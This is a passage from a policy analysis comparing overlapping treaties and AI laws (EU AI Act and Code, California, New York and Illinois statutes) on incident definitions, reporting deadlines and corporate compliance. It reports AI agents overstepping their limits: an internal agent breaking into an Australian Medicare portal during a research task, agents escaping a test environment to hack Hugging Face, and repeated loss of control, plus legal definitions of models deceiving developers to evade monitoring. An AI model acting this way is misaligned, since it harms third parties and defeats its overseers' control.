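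These changes reduced the conflict but left a gap. Neither treaty required the plants to destroy the gas, new plants had never qualified for credits, and older ones had lost most of their income from them. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted in 2016, replaced the payment with a requirement that parties destroy HFC-23 from these plants "to the extent practicable" from 2020. *Increase in Global Emissions of HFC-23 Despite Near-Total Expected Reductions* (Stanley et al., 2020) used atmospheric measurements to show that emissions reached a record in 2018, although China and India had reported large cuts, so a legal requirement alone might not be enough.

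### Conflicts that states create on purpose

The drafters of Kyoto didn't set out to undermine the ozone treaty, but governments sometimes create conflicts deliberately. Raustiala and Victor, who introduced the term "regime complex", used "strategic inconsistency" to describe making a rule in one forum that conflicts with a rule in another, to force a change there.

Plant genetic resources are the seeds and other plant material that breeders use to develop new crops. In 1983 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted a non-binding text that treated this material as the common heritage of mankind, free for anyone to use. Companies in rich countries could collect seeds at no cost, breed new varieties and claim exclusive rights over them. Developing countries, the source of much of the material, objected.

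They pursued the matter in environmental negotiations. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognises each state's sovereign rights over its genetic resources. It also calls on parties to cooperate so that patents and similar rights support the Convention's objectives and "do not run counter to" them. Two years later, governments concluded TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. It requires members to protect new plant varieties through patents or some other effective system, but doesn't require applicants to disclose where their genetic material came from.

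Developing countries then cited the Convention as a reason to add such a requirement to TRIPS. They have not succeeded there, but in 2024 the World Intellectual Property Organization, a third forum, adopted a treaty that requires patent applicants to disclose the origin of genetic resources. The inconsistency reflected a disagreement about who should profit from seeds, so better coordination between the secretariats wouldn't have removed it.

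*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), a commentary from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, describes the California, New York and Illinois AI statutes as an apparently "intentionally coordinated set". New York's original bill differed more from California's, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the two into line, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Deliberate conflict is more likely between the states and the federal government, since the latter has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as the think tank CSIS notes in *Toward a Federal Framework*. The White House Accord hasn't created such a conflict so far, because a company can keep its promises under the Accord and obey all three state laws.

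### Thresholds, definitions and deadlines in AI law

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and supports mandatory transparency as a starting point, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. How much transparency the laws produce depends on which companies they cover and which events they define as incidents.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York | Illinois |
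|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Revenue line for heavier duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Report goes to | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
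| Clock starts | When the company learns of its model's involvement (Code) | On discovery | On a determination, or on facts that support a reasonable belief | On facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" (Act); 2 to 15 days (Code) | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The New York column uses the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois column uses the engrossed bill, from before final passage, of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

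A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but would fall outside all three state laws. This mismatch doesn't stop a developer from complying with all four laws. Whether it leaves a gap depends on how dangerous such models are. The Center for Data Innovation points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that an overly broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, while an overly narrow one misses models that could do serious damage. Better training methods make this problem worse for any fixed compute threshold, because later models can do more with the same compute.

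New York and Illinois both require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, but the civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large frontier developers. A company with a model above the compute threshold and revenue below the cutoff for large developers must report incidents but faces no fine under these provisions if it doesn't. Both laws have this gap, so having two of them doesn't close it.

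The three states define a critical safety incident in nearly the same words. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
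- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises this threshold as too high. It also notes that California doesn't require companies to tell the state about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A near miss can therefore go unreported even if the company knows how serious the danger was.

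The EU's definition of a serious incident has a lower threshold for harm than the American laws do. It includes one death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If a model's advice led to one person's death, the EU would treat the death as a serious incident, but the American laws might not, unless the developer had lost control of the model.

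The EU Code sets a deadline for each type of incident: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. In the United States, the deadline depends on the state. Suppose a developer learns enough on the morning of Monday 4 January 2027 to reasonably believe that a model has deceived it in a way that meets the states' definition, and confirms this a week later. Illinois would require a report by Thursday morning, 7 January. California's deadline would be 19 January if the company "discovered" the incident when it formed that belief, or 26 January if it did so only on confirming it. New York counts 72 hours from either a determination or a reasonable belief, without stating which applies if they fall on different days. The company can avoid the uncertainty by reporting to all three states by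 Thursday morning.

The earliest deadline therefore determines when the work must be done, and the longer ones add little except the chance to send California a fuller account. If someone's life is in imminent danger, all three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours and direct the report to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

### The Medicare breach under each instrument

A breach in Australia in June 2026 tests these definitions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that the Australian government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. At around 4 or 5 a.m. Australian eastern time on 19 June, it broke into Services Australia's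 Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. According to the email, the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

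OpenAI took 54 days to identify and document the breach, and another 29 days to tell the agency. It wanted to finish investigating before giving the government a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog summary of the press coverage. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have responded better.

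California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. OpenAI is based in California, and its revenue is well above the law's threshold. Assuming that the agent's model also passes the compute threshold, OpenAI had to report the breach only if it was a critical safety incident. Nobody stole the model's weights, and nobody died or was injured. The agent carried out an unauthorised intrusion, but the damage was far less than $1 billion. The agent got around the security of an Australian server, but the public accounts don't describe it deceiving OpenAI. On these facts, SB 53 did not require a report.

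New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, and their definitions would have excluded the breach anyway. Their 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it applies only to events that count as incidents. New York's law also covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, which might exclude an internal agent that ran elsewhere.

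The EU instruments come closer to requiring a report. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were in force, but the breach doesn't clearly fit the Act's definition of a serious incident. The agent caused no known harm to health or serious damage to property, and it didn't irreversibly disrupt the portal. The case for reporting is stronger under the Code, whose five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches mentions cyberattacks. OpenAI could reply that the breach wasn't serious enough, or that the agent was an internal version and not the model it sells in Europe. Even if the Code called for a report, the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, not to the Australian government.

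| Instrument | In force on 12 August 2026 | Covers the breach, on the public facts | Due date if it did | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Probably not | No fixed date | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories | Arguable | 17 August | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | 27 August | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | 15 August | Department of Financial Services |
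| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | 15 August | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

The due dates assume that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, since it had documented the breach by then. All of them fall at least two weeks before the email to Services Australia. But none of these deadlines would have shortened the first 54 days, because none of them starts running when the event happens. A company that rarely checks what its agents have done can therefore discover a breach later and have a later deadline for reporting it.

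The Seoul commitments, the G7 questionnaire and the later White House Accord don't fill the gap, because none of them requires notice of individual incidents.

Australia's existing laws also didn't clearly require OpenAI to report the breach. The law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how the country's criminal and privacy laws may apply when an AI system gains unauthorised access to data. Criminal law can punish an intruder, but doesn't normally require the intruder to report the intrusion. The Privacy Act requires organisations to give notice of serious breaches of personal information they hold, so it depends on them noticing the breach. In this case the holder was Services Australia, which didn't know about the breach, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached personal information. Because the American AI laws apply only when the danger is extreme, OpenAI could wait 29 days without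 clearly missing a deadline in any of these instruments.

A report to California might not have reached Australia anyway. California exempts incident reports from public records requests and shares them with the legislature and governor instead (CalMatters, 2025). New York's office has discretion to pass reports to "other governmental entities", which could include a foreign government. Illinois lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as possible recipients, so it's unclear whether it could alert a foreign victim directly.

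### Whether a single instrument would have the same gaps

The Medicare gap comes mainly from drafting. All three states chose nearly the same definition, and a single federal law with that definition would also have excluded the breach. Any one state could close the gap on its own by counting any unauthorised intrusion by a model as an incident and requiring the developer to tell the victim. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists among California's remaining tasks ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

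The differences in deadlines, recipients and compute thresholds come from having several instruments, and a single text would remove them. They did little harm in the Medicare case, because no state's definition covered the breach. They would matter more for an incident that every law covered, because the same engineers would have to answer several authorities in the same week.

HFC-23 is a mixed case. Dividing the refrigerant and its by-product between two treaties helped create the problem, and bringing both under one treaty eventually led to a duty to destroy the gas. But the Russian SF6 projects responded to the same incentive, even though the Montreal Protocol doesn't control SF6. A single climate treaty that paid far more for destroying a waste gas than the destruction cost would still have encouraged plants to make more of it.

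Harmonisation can also widen a gap. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined a safety incident more broadly than California does. Its definition included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI had asked its agent to research medical spending, not to break into a server, so the Medicare breach would have had a reasonable chance of qualifying. The amendment that aligned New York with California replaced this definition with California's.

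## How states and companies choose which obligations to meet

An actor that can't meet every obligation, or would prefer not to, has to choose which to neglect. Selective compliance means choosing based on how burdensome each obligation is and what penalty the actor expects for ignoring it. A new instrument can then weaken compliance with an older one if the actor gives the new one higher priority.

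### Expected penalty per day of work

A manager who is short of staff can rank duties by how much expected penalty each day of work avoids:

priority = (chance of detection × cost of being caught) ÷ staff-days needed

The duty with the lowest priority is the first to go. The cost of being caught includes fines, lawsuits, lost contracts and bad press.

In this example, a developer's safety team has 100 working days in one quarter and three duties to carry out. All the numbers are invented.

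| Duty | Chance of detection | Cost of being caught | Staff-days | Expected penalty | Per staff-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report due within 72 hours, with a fine for missing the deadline | 60% | $1,000,000 | 20 | $600,000 | $30,000 |
| Yearly review of the safety framework, required by law | 50% | $800,000 | 50 | $400,000 | $8,000 |
| Voluntary pledge to publish the results of outside red-teaming | 10% | $200,000 | 50 | $20,000 | $400 |

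Suppose a team has 100 days to meet three duties that need 120. It completes the incident report and the framework review, which take 70 days, leaving 30 for a pledge that needs 50. It then either breaks the pledge or publishes a less detailed report than it promised and calls the pledge fulfilled.

A large developer could easily pay for the missing 20 days of staff time. But at $2,000 a day, that time would cost $40,000, while the expected penalty for breaking the pledge is only $20,000. Even a company with billions in revenue may therefore act as if it were short of staff.

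Here the added law causes the neglect. Without the yearly review, the other two duties would take 70 days and the team would do both. But suppose publishing the red-team results would also cost the company $100,000 in lost sales. The company would then break the pledge even if the team had nothing else to do, and the law would make no difference. An outsider who sees only the broken pledge can't tell the two situations apart.

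When several laws require the same report, the penalties for omitting it add up, which is one reason a company may follow the strictest rule everywhere. Noncompliance is most likely when a duty appears in only one instrument and that instrument is weakly enforced.

Few managers do this calculation in dollars, and some people keep promises because they believe in them. Still, the ranking fits the behavior of the overloaded public agencies that protected work backed by money or outside pressure. It also helps explain why states neglect treaty reports, which they can usually skip without a fine.

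### Choosing the venue

In forum shopping, a state or company instead chooses which institution or instrument will govern a matter, and it may then comply fully with the one it chose.

Trade disputes provide clear examples, because many countries belong both to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and to a regional agreement with its own procedure for settling disputes. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argues that a government choosing where to bring a complaint considers both its chance of winning and how useful the ruling will be in later disputes. A regional precedent affects only a few trading partners, whereas the complainant can use a WTO precedent in disputes with any other member, and any member can use it against the complainant.

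In one of two cases Busch looked at, Mexico took a complaint about American tariffs on brooms to a panel under NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. In the other, the United States went to the WTO to challenge Canada's protection of its magazine industry. A win there could help it against other countries with similar rules. Other governments file no complaint because they don't want to create a precedent.

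Drezner (2007), in *Regime Proliferation and World Politics*, argues that the growing number of institutions favours powerful states. Any state can choose among existing forums, but a powerful one can also create a new forum and get others to accept it. Having several sets of rules on one subject also makes it harder to show that anyone has broken them. In a long dispute over genetically modified food, the United States and the EU could each claim to be complying with the rules it preferred. The United States relied on WTO rules that require scientific proof of harm, while the EU relied on a biosafety treaty that allows precautionary bans.

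Drezner also points to the cost of expertise. Working across many treaties takes lawyers and technical specialists, whom a great power already employs and a poor country often lacks. A government can hire a Western law firm if it has the money. Even a legal victory may not help a small state much. Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case against the American ban on offshore internet gambling, but had little power to make the United States comply.

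These are selected cases, and at least one of Drezner's own goes against the pattern. In 2001, developing countries got the WTO's members to declare that patent rules should not prevent them from protecting public health, although neither the United States nor the EU wanted the declaration. Drezner considers it a temporary exception, and the United States later wrote stricter patent rules into bilateral trade agreements.

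*The power and peril of international regime complexity* (Drezner, 2009), a later version of the argument, includes "the fragmentation of reputation" among the effects of complexity. This suggests that overlap could weaken compliance even without a shortage of staff. A government that breaks one rule while keeping four similar ones may lose less of its reputation than one that breaks the only rule on the subject. In the formula, overlap would then reduce the loss from being caught. The same could be true of a company that breaks one of its five safety pledges and can point to the four it keeps.

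### Enforcement and the effects of treaties

If expected penalties drive compliance, treaties with sanctions should achieve more than treaties without them. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues tested this in a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 reported results in enough detail to be combined. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to an interview with Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

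The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and migration, so the researchers put every result on one scale by converting it into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A high Z-statistic can mean either a large effect or a small one measured precisely.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties in the other five areas (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security) had no significant effect in the intended direction. In these five areas, enforcement procedures, such as financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, were associated with better results, but procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and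 finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion that enforcement makes treaties work. Governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, so enforcement may be more a sign of commitment than a cause of success. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, perhaps because a country that breaks a trade deal risks losing access to a market it wants. Effects were also largest when studies measured from the date of signing, much smaller from ratification, and absent from the date a treaty took effect. If legal penalties were the main reason treaties worked, one would expect the opposite order.

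The meta-analysis compared treaties by subject and design, not by how many other treaties each party had joined, so it can't show whether a new treaty lowers compliance with older ones. It suggests that the number of instruments matters less than which ones carry penalties. Emilie Hafner-Burton's research on human rights, which Drezner cites, compares overlapping instruments. A country that ignores a trade agreement can lose something it values, and she found that human rights provisions in American and European trade agreements had more effect on governments' conduct than the UN's human rights treaties.

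The discouraging result on transparency applies only loosely to American state AI laws, even though they mainly require companies to publish and report information. Under a treaty, transparency usually means that governments report on themselves to other governments, which rarely punish a bad report, whereas a state attorney general can take a company to court.

### Who signed the EU Code of Practice

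Frontier developers have fewer venues to choose from than states do, since the EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells a model in Europe. They can still choose how to show that they comply. The Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and a company can sign some and refuse others.

Kroet (2025) counted 26 initial signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in August 2025. By September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code and one that had signed a single chapter.

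| Company | Chapters signed | How it shows compliance with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others | All three | By following the Code |
| xAI | Safety and security | By following the Code on safety, and by other adequate means on transparency and copyright |
| Meta | None | By other adequate means |

None of the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, has signed the Code. Meta said that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path. TechInformed reported that Elon Musk's xAI described the chapters it refused to sign as "overreach".

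Refusing to sign the EU's code of practice doesn't release a company from any duty in the AI Act. The European Commission tells companies that don't adhere to the code to demonstrate compliance in some other way (*General FAQ*). These companies give up the legal certainty that signatories get (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Bertuzzi expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines as well (*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025). A company that signs therefore accepts more specific duties in return for a lower expected penalty under the Act.

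Meta's decision is closer to forum shopping than to selective compliance, because Meta chose how to prove compliance and may still meet every duty. Neither company cited the burden of other instruments in its public explanation. A staff shortage would also be an odd reason for xAI's choice, because the safety chapter, which it signed, is the one that requires testing. xAI had already promised a safety framework at Seoul, so it could reuse some of that work. The chapters it refused cover model documentation and copyright, and signing them could expose it to competitors and to the owners of works in its training data.

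### The White House and Seoul commitments

The most detailed study of whether AI companies keep their promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to accept eight voluntary commitments on matters such as red-teaming, security and public reporting. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of compliance in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

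Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI). A company got a point only if it had published evidence, so a low score can mean that it broke its commitments or that it didn't publish evidence of keeping them. This ambiguity matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The study's abstract gives the average on this commitment as 17%, but its main text gives 23%.) Companies have strong reasons of their own to protect their weights, but also good reasons not to describe how they do it.

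High scores also need careful interpretation. Companies averaged 92% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them didn't make models that produce such content and mostly got the points anyway. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

Simple incentives could explain the results. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology, work that brings in no revenue and that nobody checks. The White House set no penalties and created no system for monitoring the companies, so they would have risked little by neglecting a commitment even if no other AI instrument had existed.

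Vague wording made it even less risky for companies to neglect a commitment. For example, companies promised to work on "protecting children" without saying what would be enough. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on only 76% of the scores before discussing them with colleagues. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous commitments. If trained scorers with a written rubric often can't agree on whether a company has kept a commitment, a journalist or an official will find it hard to prove that the company has broken one.

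The main Seoul promise was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, which anyone could check. At least ten of the 16 companies that signed at Seoul had published a framework or a draft by then: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the commitment can explain at most seven of these ten. Most of those seven came out in the two weeks before the deadline, which suggests that the date mattered even though missing it carried no fine. It is much harder for outsiders to check whether the companies then did what their frameworks described.

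### Alleged breaches of California's law

California's SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they write for themselves. So far, the only public evidence on compliance is a set of allegations against individual companies, mostly from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a single document that seems to serve both EU and California rules. Its table of contents uses the EU's term "systemic risk" and California's "critical safety incident". In the framework, OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

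According to the Midas Project, OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these tiers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI did publish risk evaluations for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. The evaluations followed its older Preparedness Framework, which has its own categories and, as the Midas Project points out, doesn't include loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

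If the allegation is correct, OpenAI kept up the framework it had chosen for itself and neglected the one with legal force, which contradicts the simplest version of the expected-penalty account. The small fine may help explain this. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for OpenAI. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is up to $600 million. OpenAI may also have kept up the older framework because customers and journalists know its ratings and would notice if they disappeared.

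### Whether overlap caused the neglect

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies at only one point in time, so their scores can't show whether compliance fell after other instruments were introduced. Nine of the companies also signed the Seoul commitments at the May 2024 summit, which allows a rough comparison. Those nine average 64% on the White House commitments, and the other seven average 39%.

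The comparison doesn't support displacement. If extra pledges usually crowded out older ones, the companies with more of them should have done worse. But it also doesn't show that more pledges make companies more reliable, because the two groups differ in other ways. The nine include the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers. These six have more money, more safety staff and more models to which the commitments apply. The companies had also been under the Seoul commitments for only seven months when the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

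OpenAI's two frameworks are the most plausible example of harm from overlap. The company already had a working procedure when new rules led it to write a second framework with different categories, and its staff may have kept following the first. Habit, or a belief that the older evaluations were enough, explains this better than a shortage of staff, because OpenAI had already done extensive testing and assigning tiers for cyberattacks would have taken little more work. But loss of control might have required new evaluations, since the older framework had no such category.

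An earlier dispute weakens the case that overlapping frameworks contributed to OpenAI's later alleged failure. In February 2026, before OpenAI had a second framework to follow, the watchdog Midas Project accused it of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The earlier and later allegations concern different failures, so the second framework could still have contributed to the later one.

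Competition could also explain the failures, even without a second instrument. A developer that holds back a model to finish a risk assessment may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait. This pressure would be greatest just before a launch and would affect any duty that delays it, even one with large fines. A shortage of compliance staff would mostly affect the duties with the smallest penalties, in weeks with many deadlines. The missing tiers all concern launches, three of them between June and September 2026, which fits competition somewhat better. But SB 53's framework duties largely apply at launches, so failures would tend to appear there whatever the cause.

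Competition can also worsen the effects of overlap. If each added instrument delays a launch by a few days, a company in a close race has more reason to skip one. Internal records of how long each assessment took, and who decided to skip any, would help separate these causes, but no developer has published them.

### Lawsuits over safety promises

The consequences of breaking a voluntary commitment can grow without any new AI instrument. In late September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena about incidents involving its models, and in November he sued. His office said in its announcement of the subpoena, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), that it was also monitoring whether the AI industry complied with California's laws.

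California's suit against OpenAI is over a July attack in which hundreds of the company's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The first page of Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public with its assurances about safeguards and broke its own internal policies. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

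Four advocacy groups brought a similar case in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same unfair competition statute. If either case succeeds on the ground that a company's safety promises were deceptive, companies would also face greater consequences if caught breaking other public promises, including those in voluntary schemes.

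The chance of detection would still limit the effect. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give his office details of all the incidents it knew about. If courts start to enforce voluntary promises, a company can reduce its risk by keeping them, but also by making fewer or vaguer ones.

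## When overlapping instruments reinforce each other

Overlap can also improve compliance, because one authority may notice a breach that another misses. A company that expects authorities to notice its breaches has more reason to comply.

### Three overseers instead of one

Suppose a developer breaks a rule that three regulators enforce, and each has a 30% chance of noticing. If each regulator's chance of noticing doesn't depend on whether the others do, the chance that all three miss the breach is 0.7³, or about 34%, so there is about a 66% chance that at least one notices it.

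But each regulator may work less hard because it expects the others to be watching. If each one's chance of noticing falls to 10%, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, which is lower than the chance with one attentive regulator. Three regulators do better than one attentive regulator only if each one's chance stays above roughly 11%.

Economists call this situation common agency, in which several principals, who want something done, supervise one agent, who does it. If principals benefit from a discovery no matter who makes it, each is tempted to leave the work to the others. How much this matters depends on the resources vigilance requires.

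Suppose first that each extra bit of vigilance costs a little more than the last, and that a lone regulator would choose a 30% chance of detection. With three regulators, one regulator's effort makes a difference only when the other two miss the breach. Under the simplest version of this assumption, each chooses the chance p that satisfies:

p = 0.3 × (1 − p)²

The solution is about 19%, and the joint chance is about 48%. The regulators do relax, but three are still clearly better than one.

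Suppose that a regulator has to hire a specialist team before it can detect anything, that the team would catch every breach, and that it costs half what catching the breach is worth. A lone regulator would always hire the team. If three regulators decide separately and follow the same strategy, each hires a team with a probability of 29%, and about 35% of the time nobody does. Adding two regulators therefore cuts detection from 100% to 65%. They could avoid this by agreeing which of them will hire a team.

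AI oversight resembles the second case more than the first, since a regulator without technical staff will learn little from a developer's risk assessment. But credit for a discovery isn't always shared. Voters elect the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois, and an attorney general gains more from bringing a prominent case than from a colleague bringing it.

Common agency can also fail in the opposite way, with the principals together asking for too much because each ignores the time its demands take from the agent's work for the others. The staffing problem behind treaty congestion arises this way.

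The 66% figure also depends on the regulators noticing breaches independently. Suppose half of all breaches fall outside a definition that all three regulators use, so none of them can notice those breaches. If each regulator notices 60% of the rest, it still has a 30% chance of noticing a breach overall, but the chance that at least one of them notices it is only about 47%.

| Regulators | Chance that each notices | Chance that at least one notices |
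|---|---|---|
| One, attentive | 30% | 30% |
| Three, independent | 30% | 66% |
| Three, with a shared blind spot | 30% on average | 47% |
| Three, relaxing somewhat as vigilance gets costlier | 19% | 48% |
| Three, relaxing a lot | 10% | 27% |

AI regulators depend heavily on what developers report, so they are likely to miss many of the same problems. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack from Hugging Face. If so, it could not have reported the attack any earlier, however many regulators required it to. An auditor, an outside evaluator or an employee who can safely report a violation therefore adds more than another regulator that receives the same report.

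Some environmental regulators accept duplication for this reason. Andrew Farmer studied EU directives on water and industrial pollution and concluded that regulating the same situation twice can be worthwhile as a safety net, even though it creates more work for those who implement and enforce the rules. Van Asselt (2007) called this conclusion counterintuitive in *Rüdiger Wolfrum and Nele Matz, Conflicts in International Environmental Law*, a review of two books on the subject.

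### How environmental institutions affect one another

Farmer's chapter is part of the largest study of whether overlapping institutions help or hinder each other, Oberthür and Gehring's *Institutional Interaction in Global Environmental Governance* (2006). The study started from six international regimes, such as those on climate change and trade in endangered species, and five EU directives. Specialists on each of these eleven institutions looked for cases in which it had affected another institution or been affected by one, whether or not the case had attracted political attention, and together they found 163.

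Each case had to have one source, one target and one causal path between them, so two treaties that influenced each other counted as at least two cases. The specialists then coded each case by several criteria, including whether the influence supported the target institution (synergy) or undermined it (disruption).

A clear majority of the cases were synergistic, and about a quarter were disruptive. More than 80% of the cases within environmental policy were synergistic, but most of those that crossed into another field, such as trade, were disruptive. About half of the synergies were unintended.

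Efforts to control North Sea pollution show how instruments with nearly the same members and aims can reinforce each other. A treaty already covered the area in the 1980s, when ministers from the surrounding countries began holding conferences that produced non-binding declarations. The conferences gave the issue more political weight. Governments later turned the declarations into binding duties under the regional treaty and EU law, which had stronger means of enforcement.

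AI safety frameworks have followed a similar path, from the Seoul promise to a legal duty in California. A company that had already written a framework had less reason to fight a bill requiring one, though the order of events doesn't prove that the promise led to the law.

Earlier research was more pessimistic, which Gehring and Oberthür (2008), in *Interplay*, attribute partly to a focus on politically prominent conflicts. In the best-known case, people feared that the World Trade Organization would strike down trade restrictions in environmental treaties. More than twenty such treaties contained trade measures by then, but no government had brought a WTO dispute over one. Negotiators had learned to write restrictions that fitted the trade rules, and the WTO had become more willing to accept them.

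The 163 cases are weaker evidence about compliance than the percentages suggest. Oberthür and Gehring chose institutions they expected to interact significantly, and they warn that the sample isn't statistically representative. Van Asselt points out that the book also doesn't establish how large the effects were. A small exchange of ideas between two treaties and a seriously damaging conflict each count as one case. A few conflicts as damaging as the one over HFC-23 could outweigh dozens of minor synergies.

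The design is also poorly suited to finding overload. An environment ministry may fall behind because of the combined work from thirty treaties, none of which would have caused the problem alone. A method that looks for one source and one target would probably miss this. Oberthür and Gehring also left out efforts to streamline reporting requirements, which they thought had little effect on how well institutions perform. Their result is good evidence that environmental instruments are usually compatible in content, but it doesn't show whether governments have enough staff to carry them all out.

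### States with many environmental ties

In *International Linkages and Environmental Sustainability*, Ward (2006) treated environmental regimes as a network that connects countries and measured how central each country was. More central countries did better on four indicators of sustainability. If treaties crowded each other out, these countries should have done worse, all else equal.

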